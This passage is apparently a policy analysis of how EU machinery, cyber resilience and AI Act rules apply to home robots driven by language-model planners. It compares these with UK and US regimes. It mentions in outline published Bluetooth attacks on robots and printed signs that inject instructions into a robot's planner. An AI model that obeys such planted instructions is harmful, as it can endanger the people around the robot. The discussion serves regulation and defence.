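The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (EUR-Lex, 2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum easily fits that description. The regulation doesn't define "appliance", so the maker of a two-armed robot that does housework and has Wi-Fi could argue that it is one too.

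If that argument succeeded, the machinery rules on attackers described below would not apply to the robot. It would still have to meet the radio equipment law, which has had cybersecurity requirements since August 2025, and later the Cyber Resilience Act. It would make little sense for a robot that can break someone's arm to face weaker safety rules in a kitchen than in a factory, so a careful maker would treat it as machinery.

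### What the Machinery Regulation requires against attackers

The Machinery Regulation requires a machine's control system to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, not create a hazard.

The maker must also identify the software and data that the robot's safety depends on, and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The robot must be able to show which safety-relevant software is installed and must record evidence of any change to it. Secure boot and signed updates would help meet these requirements, though the regulation doesn't prescribe either.

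Other rules resemble the protections in a well-designed industrial plant. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, and a lost network connection must not create one. A robot with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space. This rule is hard to apply to a robot that "helps around the house", because that description covers almost any task. The maker should define the task more narrowly, for example by excluding stairs, knives and loads over 5 kg.

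The maker of a robot like the Unitree G1 would struggle to defend a Bluetooth flaw under these rules. Researchers have already published two Bluetooth attacks on Unitree's robots, so another is foreseeable.

A printed sign that misleads the planner is a less obvious case. It doesn't corrupt any software, so the rules on corruption don't fit it well. The rule on malicious third parties fits better because it covers any outside influence that leads to a hazard. After so many published demonstrations, a maker could hardly claim that a misleading sign was unforeseeable. But the regulation doesn't mention prompt injection, so authorities and courts will have to decide whether it covers such signs.

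### Who checks the robot

The regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product, which the European Parliament lists in its summary. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether sold separately or built into a machine.

For the home robot, the work would probably divide as follows.

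| Part | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Language-model planner with no safety function | The robot's maker |
| Person detector that stops the arms and has self-evolving behaviour | A notified body, for that system only |
| Conventional safety controller from a supplier | The supplier, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, otherwise a notified body |
| Arms, battery and the rest | The robot's maker |

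The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that keeps learning in the home clearly qualifies, but a maker could argue that one whose training ended at the factory doesn't, because its behaviour no longer changes. That reading would exempt many learned safety functions from outside assessment, even though a detector that has stopped learning can also miss a child behind a sofa.

The planner is the part most exposed to hidden instructions, yet its maker can assess it without outside review. This is reasonable for dangers that an independent safety function can contain, such as a fast-moving arm, but much less so for a robot bringing the wrong medicine, since no speed limit or person detector would prevent that.

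### What goes in the file

The maker has to prepare a technical file before sale and keep it for at least ten years. According to the Machinery Regulation, the file must contain:

- a description of the robot and its intended use
- the risk assessment, with the protective measures and the remaining risks
- drawings, and the standards that the maker applied
- the results of calculations, tests and inspections
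- the source code or logic of safety-related software, if an authority needs it to check compliance
- for an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the system's capabilities and limits, and how the maker developed and tested it

The risk assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the maker designed the robot's behaviour to evolve, the assessment must also cover hazards that could arise later as a result.

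The regulation sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials. A maker could therefore include in its file a test of 100 runs with no failures, even though the true failure rate could still reasonably be 3%. An authority can reject this evidence as too weak, but it usually sees the file only if it asks for it, perhaps after an accident. Buyers get the instructions and the declaration but have no right to the rest of the file.

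Harmonised standards would make the evidence easier to judge. These are European standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, and a product that meets one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. EN 50742 is a new standard on protecting machines against corruption. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the standard aims to stop unauthorised interference from compromising a machine's control functions, especially its safety functions.

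Guidance is still incomplete. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards are available. According to IBF Solutions, the European Commission's guide to the regulation exists only as draft chapters that may still change.

### Standards for robots, including those that balance

ISO 10218:2025, the main international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for its installation at a workplace. The 2025 edition added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard excludes consumer products, so a home-robot maker can use its methods but can't rely on it as evidence of compliance. ISO 13482 is more relevant to home robots because it covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Its first edition dates from 2014, long before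 language models were used to plan household tasks.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which is difficult to meet for a legged robot that falls when it loses power. The regulation allows a maker to leave out the emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk, but a home robot that cannot be stopped in an emergency would be hard to justify.

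ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. It could give makers an agreed way to test a controlled stop, but a maker of legged home robots would still have to show that the method is safe around children, pets and stairs. A wide, wheeled base would avoid most of this difficulty.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). It therefore applies to the robot whether or not the robot counts as machinery.

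From December 2027, makers must build security into a product's planning, design, development and maintenance, according to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*. The act requires secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a list of the product's software components. Makers must also repair flaws without delay during a support period of at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time.

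Most makers can assess their own products, but those in the act's stricter categories, which include smart-home assistants and security cameras, may need assessment by a notified body. A home robot that can answer questions and patrol the house at night has features of both, so its maker should check which category fits its main function.

Makers must already report any actively exploited flaw and any severe security incident they become aware of, according to *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026). The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the platform opened on 11 September. In exceptional cases, a national team can delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries, according to the European Commission.

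An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act*. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

These deadlines would probably not have made Shark fix its vacuums sooner, because there was no evidence that attackers were exploiting the flaw. The duty to repair flaws without delay would have been more useful, but it doesn't start until December 2027. A reporting duty also does little against a supplier like Videostrong, which would have had to report its own backdoor.

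Robots already in people's homes get less protection. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 generally fall under the act only if someone substantially modifies them later. The reporting duty, however, covers older products too, and it continues after the support period, when the duty to handle vulnerabilities ends. The maker of a ten-year-old robot may therefore have to tell the authorities that criminals are taking it over, but not have to fix the vulnerability they are using.

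### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These duties include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and resistance to attacks. Before the Omnibus, they were due to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, alongside the machinery rules.

The new law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, says that machine makers won't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

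The new requirements will cover only AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. AI that is a component of a product falls into this class only if it is a safety component and the product needs outside assessment. A safety component is one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

The planner's purpose is to get the housework done. According to the introduction to the Omnibus, AI intended only for automation or convenience has no safety function. But the planner's failure could endanger someone, for instance if it has the robot leave a knife within a child's reach, so it may meet the second part of the definition. Even then, the planner would probably not be high-risk, because a robot whose learned software has no safety function doesn't need outside assessment under machinery law. Whether the planner is high-risk is less clear if the same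 robot also has a self-evolving person detector that a notified body must check.

A robot with Wi-Fi may also come under the AI Act as radio equipment, because the Omnibus left the radio law on the list of laws to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply in full. This could matter if the maker avoids the Machinery Regulation by calling the robot a household appliance. Whether the radio law requires outside assessment generally depends on whether the maker has followed harmonised standards, so the Commission should clarify how the radio law and the AI Act apply to robots.

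The requirements for high-risk AI will probably apply to the robot's learned safety functions from August 2028, but may never apply to its planner. This is a weakness in the law, because the Omnibus describes unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attacks as risks specific to AI, and a language-model planner has both.

### When the cloud model changes after sale

Suppose the cloud company replaces the planner's model six months after the robot goes on sale, and with the new model the robot starts carrying hot pans past children. Under machinery law, the robot's maker is still the company mainly responsible, because it declared that the robot was safe, including when connected to remote services. If the maker has reason to believe the robot no longer meets the requirements, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and tell the authorities if people are at risk.

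Under the Machinery Regulation, the cloud company could become responsible only by making a "substantial modification" to the machine. This can be a digital change, but the maker must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures for the machine's stability or strength. A model update will rarely meet all these conditions, partly because makers know that cloud models change and can hardly call an update unforeseen.

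An owner who connects a different agent to the robot for private use doesn't take on the maker's duties, even if the change counts as a substantial modification. A company that made the same change to robots in a care home could take on those duties.

The Cyber Resilience Act treats remote processing as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker designed it or was responsible for its design. A general-purpose model that the maker rents probably falls outside that definition, but the maker would still have to cover the product's connection to the model in its risk assessment.

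Putting the duty on the robot's maker makes sense because only the maker can limit the robot's speed and force locally. But the maker needs a contract that lets it keep the old AI model until it has tested the new one, and a small robot company may not have enough bargaining power to get those terms. Without them, it should design the robot to stay safe whatever the cloud service sends.

Compensation for injuries falls under separate product liability rules. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new ones, which treat software as a product and can make the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the product's maker.

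### The UK and the United States

Britain's rules for connectable consumer products have applied since April 2024 and are much narrower. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and the minimum period for security updates. Makers assess their own products and supply a statement of compliance. The rules are cheap to follow and easy to check, but the password ban doesn't deal with a shared Bluetooth key or a cloud service that fails to check who owns a robot. Makers also choose how long to provide updates, so a robot could legally come with one year of support.

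No general US federal law requires the maker of a home robot to prove the robot's cybersecurity before sale. Apart from restrictions on some foreign equipment, the United States relies mostly on recalls, lawsuits and state laws, such as California's requirement that connected devices have "reasonable" security features.

The US Cyber Trust Mark, set up by the FCC in 2024, is a voluntary label meant to help buyers choose consumer devices that meet a security standard. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC had investigated the company's links to China, which was a serious setback. Even if the programme had worked, the label would not have covered whether a robot moves safely.

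In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked the public for information on the security of AI agents, including indirect prompt injection and agents whose actions affect the real world. The request could lead to useful guidance, but it imposes no duties. An American manufacturer that also sells in Europe will probably make one version that meets EU rules, so American buyers may benefit from those rules too.

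### Objections on cost and overlap

Industry's main complaint was that a machine maker would have to satisfy both the AI Act and machinery law for the same AI system. The EU largely accepted this, and acknowledged in the Omnibus that applying both laws might lead to overlaps and that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks* describes the change as the end of "double regulation". It also cites a European Investment Bank report in which 62% of EU firms named regulatory fragmentation and the difficulty of compliance as main barriers to investment and exports. That figure covers firms and regulations of every kind, so it is weak evidence about robots.

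Supporters of the AI Act can reply that it and the Machinery Regulation were never simple duplicates. Traditional machinery rules deal with crushing, cutting and falling, while the AI Act deals with problems such as poor training data and manipulated models. The act also already let companies combine the paperwork. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Omnibus moved the protection rather than dropping it, but that will be true only once the Commission has written the new requirements. Makers may be subject to the Machinery Regulation for about 18 months before these requirements apply.

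The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act still partly overlap, since both require protection against tampering. A maker can cover both laws in a single declaration, and an EU cybersecurity certificate can count towards the machinery rules on corruption and control systems. Notified bodies must take small companies' needs into account when setting fees.

A maker that uses a learned, self-evolving system to keep a robot's arms away from people has to pay a notified body to examine that system. The maker can often avoid this expense by using conventional sensors and a separate safety controller instead, which also makes the robot easier to test.
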